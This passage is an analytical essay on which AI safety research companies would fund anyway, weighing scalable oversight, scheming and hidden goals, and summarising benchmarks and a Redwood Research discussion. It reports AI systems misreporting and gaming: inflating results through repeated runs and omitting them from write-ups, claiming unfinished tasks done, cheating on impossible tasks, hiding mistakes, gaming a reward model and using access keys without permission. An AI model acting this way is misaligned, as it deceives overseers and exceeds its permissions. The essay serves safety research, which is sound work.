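How much this work helps safety depends on the type of research. Carlsmith distinguishes "number-go-up" work, which aims to improve a clear numerical measure, from what he calls normal science, where people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Scientists disagree about these judgments, but experiments and mathematics have usually settled their disagreements eventually. In conceptual research, including philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

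Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science. Researchers who train a model to have a hidden objective and then try to detect it are experimenting much as a biologist would. In some ways their work is easier than a biologist's, because they can inspect every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. If companies learn to trust AI to do biology, they should be able to trust it to do this kind of alignment research.

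AI that could do such experiments well might then help with the conceptual work. He suggests, for example, keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. AI researchers could design and run many such tests to find out which oversight methods work. They could also study how a model's behaviour on moderately difficult problems predicts its behaviour on harder ones.

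Carlsmith gives reasons why feedback work done for products may not be enough for safety. A company can pay for another training run if one fails, but it may not get a second attempt after a mistake in the case for releasing a dangerous model. Companies might also automate their capabilities research first, because so much of it has clear measures, and turn to fields like biology only when their models are far more powerful. Even methods that transferred well would then arrive too late. And some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out which threats to worry about or what would count as an adequate argument for safety.

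### Research judgement on measurable tasks

If companies' need for good AI researchers is having the effect Carlsmith describes, models should be getting better at research judgement. On one measure, they are improving very quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The tested model described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran it and reported back. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and defending a model against hostile prompts.

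The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically needed about 17 hours on one chip to match a result that took an expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results rose more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

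The cause of the improvement is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models directly for this kind of judgement, in which case it improved as a by-product of general progress. That would be encouraging for transfer, since the skill would have improved without anyone paying for it specifically. If developers were training for it, the results show only that they pay for judgement that speeds up their own research, as one would expect.

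All eight tasks were deliberately easy to score, which makes them a poor guide to work that nobody can check. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn ran versions of four tasks without telling the model how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

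How the models handled the hidden test is perhaps more informative. Both almost always built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its training data, and they often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test would contain. Deciding what to measure when the real target is unavailable is a large part of alignment research, so some progress on it may suggest that product-driven improvements transfer. However, the task still had a real score, which Jaffe and Sherburn could use to find out which model's test was better.

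Even when the score was visible, the models had weaknesses that affect how far they can be trusted. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Auditing found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, but Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful prompts and tasks that were hard to cheat on. A company can take the same care with its own research targets without learning how to prevent cheating when the target is vague.

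Other evidence suggests that companies don't yet rely on AI for the decisions that are hardest to score. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment of four leading developers by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. In the *rTaste* experiments, agents proposed inexpensive tests of ideas from a recent paper, but were comparatively poor at judging their own proposals. Companies have a commercial reason to improve agents' judgement about what to try next, because it would save a lot of computing power, but they can also leave these decisions to people for now.

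Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to measure judgement about safety research specifically. It was built from 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, which experienced researchers had compared. Other researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. This is at least one example of a company working on a part of safety research that is hard to verify. But because agreement is hard to get on such questions, Anthropic concentrated on cases where people do agree. A model could therefore score very well and be no use for the disputes that divide the field, and a model trained on the benchmark would be learning to win researchers' approval.

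### Errors that iteration doesn't correct

Bowkis and colleagues explain why that approval may be a poor guide in alignment research even if no model is scheming. A bad idea in capabilities research usually produces a bad score, but alignment researchers have no safe way to test directly whether a very capable model would do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the model they care about.

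This makes Carlsmith's categories somewhat harder to apply. An experiment on a small model may be normal science, but deciding whether its result applies to a much larger one can be closer to conceptual research. Carlsmith accepts that any argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do that part themselves while AI does the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that the experiments also involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Someone who checks only the final argument accepts all of those judgements without checking them.

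Some of the mistakes may also be unlike any that people make. For instance, an AI agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily spot that but might never think to look.

Combining the results is another source of error. Suppose ten studies each produce a reassuring result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would pass every study as easily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high, even though there are no mistakes in any study's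 experiments.

Using AI models as researchers would probably make this worse, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots. A company could run a thousand copies and get far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but have no measurements of how often automated safety research goes wrong. The argument still bears fairly directly on incentives. A developer that uses AI for capabilities research learns about many of its errors from failed training runs and disappointing products, and pays to correct them. If it overestimates a model's safety, it can release the model sooner and may not discover the mistake for a long time. Even if product research transferred to nearly every part of safety research, it could still leave errors in judging a model's safety uncorrected.

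### Tests of open-ended research

So far, AI has trouble with open-ended research even when companies would benefit from it directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new method of training language models. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human method, unknown to the models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access.

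On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models' write-ups suggested better results than these.

The models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods contributed little or drew on existing work.

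Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training scored better but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method, which it presented without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results.

This test concerned a single invention, and the models have improved since. It also doesn't contradict *TasteVal*, which rewarded better choices among experiments and didn't require a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models and found none with an essential component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so their tasks may not have required it.

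Epoch AI's results support both sides of the argument about incentives. Overselling persists in capabilities research, where it wastes the company's own money, so it can't be evidence that companies neglect only safety. A company that wants automated researchers will have to deal with it, and some of what it learns should be useful elsewhere. But Epoch AI could expose the inflated results because it had a clear measure and a human method to compare them with. A company can arrange similar checks for many of its own projects, and may then get honest reports about training methods but not about anything it can't measure.

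*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on work without a clear measure of success. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They completed all of the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the same work, points out that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

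Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the agents finished the engineering and had their research rejected, which is what one would expect if developers had so far improved mainly the work they can check. Developers have a strong commercial reason to make agents better at AI research, since they hope to build better models that way. This will take many more judgements like these, which the authors could give only because they had already spent a long time on the same question. Companies can hire people with that experience for most of the problems that hold up their products, but nobody has yet worked out whether a model more capable than its overseers will stay honest.

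## Telling which research projects would happen anyway

Someone choosing a safety research project will find that a field as broad as scalable oversight includes some projects that companies will fund and some that they won't. Whether a company would do a given project in time depends largely on who would notice if the problem went unsolved and who would suffer the consequences. The table applies both questions to three projects on the training signal, then to three on catastrophe avoidance.

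| Project | Who notices a failure | Who bears the cost | Would a firm act in time? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper preference data | The developer, from its own bills | The developer | Yes | High |
| Graders for professional documents | Clients and their experts, sometimes late | Clients, then the developer | Yes, for errors an expert can find | Fairly high |
| Oversight of conceptual research on which experts disagree | Perhaps nobody | Anyone who relies on the research, including the public | Probably not | Moderate |
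| Stopping coding agents from deleting data | The customer, almost at once | The customer, then the developer | Yes | High |
| Filters against biological misuse | Hired testers, or the public after an attack | Mostly the public | Partly, because of reputation and law | Moderate |
| Detecting hidden goals that have produced no incident | Perhaps nobody | Mostly the public | Probably not enough | Fairly low |

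Companies will probably handle research on preference data and data deletion, although the first is training-signal research and the second is catastrophe avoidance. They have much weaker reasons to work on disputed conceptual research or hidden goals, which also belong to different fields.

Research on preference data is the easiest to identify as work that would happen anyway. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, so a method that cut this by a tenth would save one company $100 million a year. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would do it.

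Professional documents are harder to grade, but an expert who looks closely can usually find the errors. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay about misaligned models quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used Claude to write a paper. After days of corrections, Claude could find no more mistakes. Schwartz then discovered that it had left a requested source of uncertainty out of a plot because the variations looked too large, and had smoothed the curve. A developer can pay physicists to catch such errors, and has a reason to because physicists are customers. Another commenter thought customers might even reward improvements they couldn't name, because apps built by a more conscientious model would be nicer to use. This probably does give developers an incentive to make those improvements, but a weak one.

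The commercial incentive is weaker still for conceptual research. Carlsmith argues that market pressure will improve the evaluation of empirical science, but his argument doesn't cover conceptual work. We can be at most moderately confident that the incentive is weaker here, because a company might find a general training method that also benefits conceptual research.

### Catastrophes with and without a complaint

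Customers complain when an agent deletes their data, but deletion is only one way agents exceed their permissions. According to Greenblatt, models working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys or change settings without permission, or cross security boundaries. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness" and reports it in its system cards. A customer may be happy with an agent that uses someone else's access key and finishes the job early. The high confidence in the table therefore applies to deleted data, but perhaps not to agents that exceed their permissions without upsetting anyone.

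Companies already pay for filters against biological misuse, though perhaps not enough. An attacker who gets past a filter has no reason to report the gap. The work also depends heavily on broad commercial incentives, which can change quickly.

Hidden goals are the least certain case. Companies publish tests for them, so some of this work would happen anyway. But even a company that intends to respond to evidence may never get any. In the discussion of Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt considered a future in which AI does all AI research and the models are scheming. He guessed that there would be a 50% chance of evidence he would regard as a smoking gun, and a 75% chance of decently strong evidence from model organisms.

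Suppose someone gives scheming a 20% chance at that stage, and no clear evidence of it appears. If scheming would produce such evidence 50% of the time, as Greenblatt estimated, and there are no false alarms, the chance falls only to about 11%. He also thought clear evidence might not be enough, because a company could well keep using the model internally even if people agreed that it was probably scheming.

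The table can help with choosing projects even when confidence in its estimates is low. Suppose two projects would each do 100 units of good if nobody else did them. For cheaper preference data, the chance that a company does the work in time might be 95% to 99%, which leaves 1 to 5 units for an outsider. For hidden goals, the chance might be 20% to 80%, which leaves 20 to 80 units. The second range is much wider, but its lowest value is four times the highest value in the first. This advantage could disappear if research on hidden goals were much less likely to succeed.

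### Work that companies had already begun

A prediction that a company would have done something anyway can rarely be checked, but Greenblatt's essay came close to providing a test. In April 2026 he complained, among other things, that Claude models left large tasks unfinished and said they were done. A commenter then reported having spoken privately, at least a month before the essay, with a firm that builds training environments for Anthropic. The firm said Anthropic had given its suppliers new rules meant to prevent some of the same behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 came out within days of the essay, and the commenter found it better in some of these respects, especially at finishing the whole task. Another commenter said Anthropic's announcement claimed similar improvements.

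This is secondhand evidence from one supplier, but the rules came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused them. A researcher who read the essay and set out to make Claude finish its tasks would have been duplicating work already well under way.

A company may work on a problem without solving it. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced that month, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. Greenblatt noted that earlier models had similar rates, although he guessed that Anthropic was explicitly trying to lower them. If a company keeps failing to fix a problem it wants to fix, an outsider with a different idea may still contribute a lot.

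Some small projects may also be neglected even though they are closely related to well-funded work. One commenter looked for academic research on models that downplay flaws in their answers and found little. The commenter built a toy version of the problem, a word game in which each pair of words must appear in a common phrase. A model can get the reward model to overrate its answers by stressing how common its phrases are, even when they aren't, and it usually doesn't mention the trick in its written reasoning. A project like this costs little and gives other researchers a simple case to study. A company would benefit more from better training data, which directly fixes the fault in its product.

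### Christiano's list

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* lists four kinds of feedback-related work that Christiano was particularly excited about in 2023. He chose them for their relevance to alignment and wasn't trying to predict what companies would fund.

- Making systems robust where developers can't train on examples from real use, or where an acceptable failure rate is small compared with the size of the training set.
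- Getting more correct answers where overseers can't easily judge them and no other feedback on the final result is available during training.
- Fixing clear cases in which a model seems to know something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else.
- Deliberately creating small examples of the most dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well until it can turn on its overseers.

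Conceptual research closely fits the second item. Christiano suggested giving the overseers better tools, or studying how well training carries over from subjects with feedback to subjects without it. Hidden goals are relevant to the other three items. Cheaper preference data isn't on the list, and professional graders mostly aren't, because an expert is a source of feedback. Biological misuse isn't on it either, because a model that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user wants, which isn't an alignment failure in Christiano's sense.

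The list agrees with the table fairly well, but the match is poor for rare failures. Christiano counts a failure as rare if it is unlikely to appear in the training set, whereas a company hears about whatever happens to its customers. Suppose a coding agent destroys data once in every million tasks. A training set of 33,000 examples, about as many prompts as Ouyang and colleagues used for their comparisons, has only a 3% chance of containing a case. But if the agent does 100 million tasks a month, about 100 customers a month will lose their data, so the company will work hard to prevent this failure even though it is on Christiano's list. If the agent instead destroyed data once in a trillion tasks, incidents would be more than 800 years apart on average, and customers would give the company no reason to look for the failure.

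Someone who wants to work on rare failures should therefore ask how often they would occur in the product, as well as in training. Christiano pointed out that researchers can study very low failure rates in artificial settings where nothing terrible happens. Redwood did this when it tried to stop a model from writing stories in which people get hurt. A company has little use for such a setting because it can wait for failures to happen in its product and learn from them.

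The third item also includes some commercially attractive work. Christiano thought a mundane failure such as obvious untruths would be interesting to fix if the failure were clearly an alignment problem, but customers dislike obvious untruths too. He wanted researchers to justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure.

### Greenblatt's advice

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt advised safety researchers to work on overselling and sloppiness only where checking is hardest. He thought they should try to make AI useful for conceptual research and leave most of the misbehaviour in ordinary software engineering to the companies.

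They should also make sure the work helps safety more than it helps capabilities. This is difficult when companies want something similar. For example, a safety researcher who makes a coding agent more honest has probably also helped to sell it. Greenblatt would look for work that people focused on capabilities wouldn't eventually do, or that is valuable to have sooner. He counts a company's commercial gain as a downside because he thinks faster progress in AI capabilities is bad.

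His third suggestion was to press companies to move some of their own effort from capabilities to fixing sloppy work. Suppose a company has 100 people improving capabilities (the numbers here are invented). If ten outsiders fix the sloppiness, the company gets a better product and still has 100 people on capabilities. If public criticism persuades it to reassign ten of its staff to the problem, ten people still work on sloppiness but only 90 work on capabilities. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's view of capabilities progress would prefer the second outcome, and it may take fewer than ten people to bring about.

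Outsiders can only hold a company to what they can check, which is a weakness of pressure that Greenblatt doesn't discuss. A campaign against false reports of finished work might succeed because users can see whether the work is finished. A campaign for better judgement about alignment theory would have no comparable evidence, and the company could respond with a benchmark. So pressure seems best suited to moderately visible faults, and direct research to the least visible ones. For the latter, Greenblatt thinks someone will eventually have to build difficult tests of open-ended work and train models to do well on them.

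Greenblatt wasn't very confident in any of this, and called the appendix it comes from somewhat low-effort. If companies failed to fix the problem even though it hurt them, outsiders who had held back to avoid helping them would have left a potentially catastrophic problem unsolved. There is also a case for fixing ordinary sloppiness, since a sloppy model has to be more capable to do the same amount of useful safety research. Greenblatt thinks the danger of scheming depends mostly on how capable a model is, so getting the same help from a sloppier model means taking more risk.

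Some people are already following the first part of the advice with money from outside the companies. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a 2025 talk about the plans of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Pfau called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight even if one ignores deceptive models. Pfau later helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from that team and the research group Timaeus. Another founder is Irving, who expanded OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites both theorists and experimentalists to apply and rules out large training runs.

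Reed (2026), who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, describes the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence as broadly similar. Irving thinks that the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Resolution is pursuing what Reed calls neglected research bets. If the companies' plans are similar, an idea that none of them has adopted is less likely to be pursued without outside money, though all of them may have had reason to reject it. The next funder would need to account for Resolution's $160 million when judging whether the same ideas are still neglected.

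### Whether the field overinvests in scheming research

The longest reply to Greenblatt's essay argued that safety researchers put too much effort into research on scheming compared with scalable oversight. The copies of the discussion don't show the commenter's name, but it was very probably Sam Marks of Anthropic. The commenter works at an AI company and had read an early draft, another participant refers to "Sam's takes", and Marks is the only Sam thanked for comments or discussion in Redwood Research's essay.

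Marks accepted most of Greenblatt's description, and said the essay had persuaded him that the faults were more common than he had thought. But he objected that Greenblatt had left out the good news. Marks thought today's models don't pursue harmful goals across many situations, or deliberately undermine their training and the audits that follow it, although a few years earlier this had seemed plausible for models this capable. He thought they overstate their work because of habits picked up in training, which are easier to detect and measure than a plan would be, and that many people in the field hadn't adjusted their priorities to this. He had believed for some years that scheming research got too large a share, and was now more confident. He had also come to think that too few people worked directly on automating alignment research.

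Another participant questioned the good news, because early versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases taken steps to hide their mistakes. Marks called this terrifying to read in a system card. He strongly doubted that the final version had merely learned to hide its mistakes better, and wanted to see whether the behaviour returned in later models before drawing big conclusions.

Greenblatt agreed that current models are very unlikely to be scheming, but this changed his mind less. He thought that in 2024 he would have given only about a 2% chance of scheming in models as capable as Mythos, and someone who had expected scheming by now should revise their views much more than someone who hadn't. Marks didn't think scheming was very unlikely in more capable models, but he thought it would arrive later than people had expected, perhaps after AI could already do alignment research at a human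 level.

Greenblatt thought there was, or at least had been, too little work on making AI better at conceptual tasks that are extremely hard to check. He also thought there was too little work on control and model organisms, which deal with scheming, but he had no strong view on whether scheming research as a whole got too much effort.

He roughly estimated that perhaps a third of the risk comes from models that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two thirds comes later, when people should ideally have handed safety research over to AI. But he tentatively suggested putting about 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier schemers as into making the handover go well, because he thought work on the handover was much harder to separate from making AI more capable.

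If both kinds of work were equally tractable, the logarithmic model would divide effort in proportion to risk, with 33% going to early schemers and 67% to the handover. Greenblatt's ratio gives 60% to early schemers. That split is justified only if the same effort would remove about three times as large a share of the risk from early schemers as of the risk from the handover, after allowing for harm from faster capabilities. If it would remove only twice as large a share, the split should be even.

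Marks disputed the advantage. He thought there were many things to try on the handover, as in capabilities work, even if clear successes are hard to achieve. For example, people could build environments for training AIs to do alignment research. He thought the options for reducing the risk of scheming were somewhat narrower. He conceded that handover work blends into capabilities research, which makes it socially awkward for safety researchers, but he found it plausible that more of them should do it.

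The disagreement is therefore mostly about which projects are available. Companies want AI researchers too, so they might build many of the environments Marks has in mind anyway, and Greenblatt's advice would then rule those out. An environment that rewards sound reasoning about a disputed alignment question would be much more worthwhile for an outsider to build, but nobody knows how to build one.

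Others in the Redwood Research discussion doubted that such environments would solve the problem Marks cares about. One argued that the approach would stop working once models produce better research than people. Until then, people can build useful environments because their own results show what a model should have achieved. After that, they can no longer reliably tell how good the research is, or whether a model is doing its best. More environments of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would the companies' experience of building them.

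Another participant agreed with Marks that scheming isn't happening now, and wanted research to focus on measuring and monitoring it, since there is not yet much to mitigate. Greenblatt preferred to work on remedies as well. He thought scheming might leave no clear evidence, and expected people to be more willing to believe in it if they had a plausible way to deal with it. If he is right, a company without a remedy is less likely to recognise the problem, so it would be a mistake to wait for the company to ask for one.
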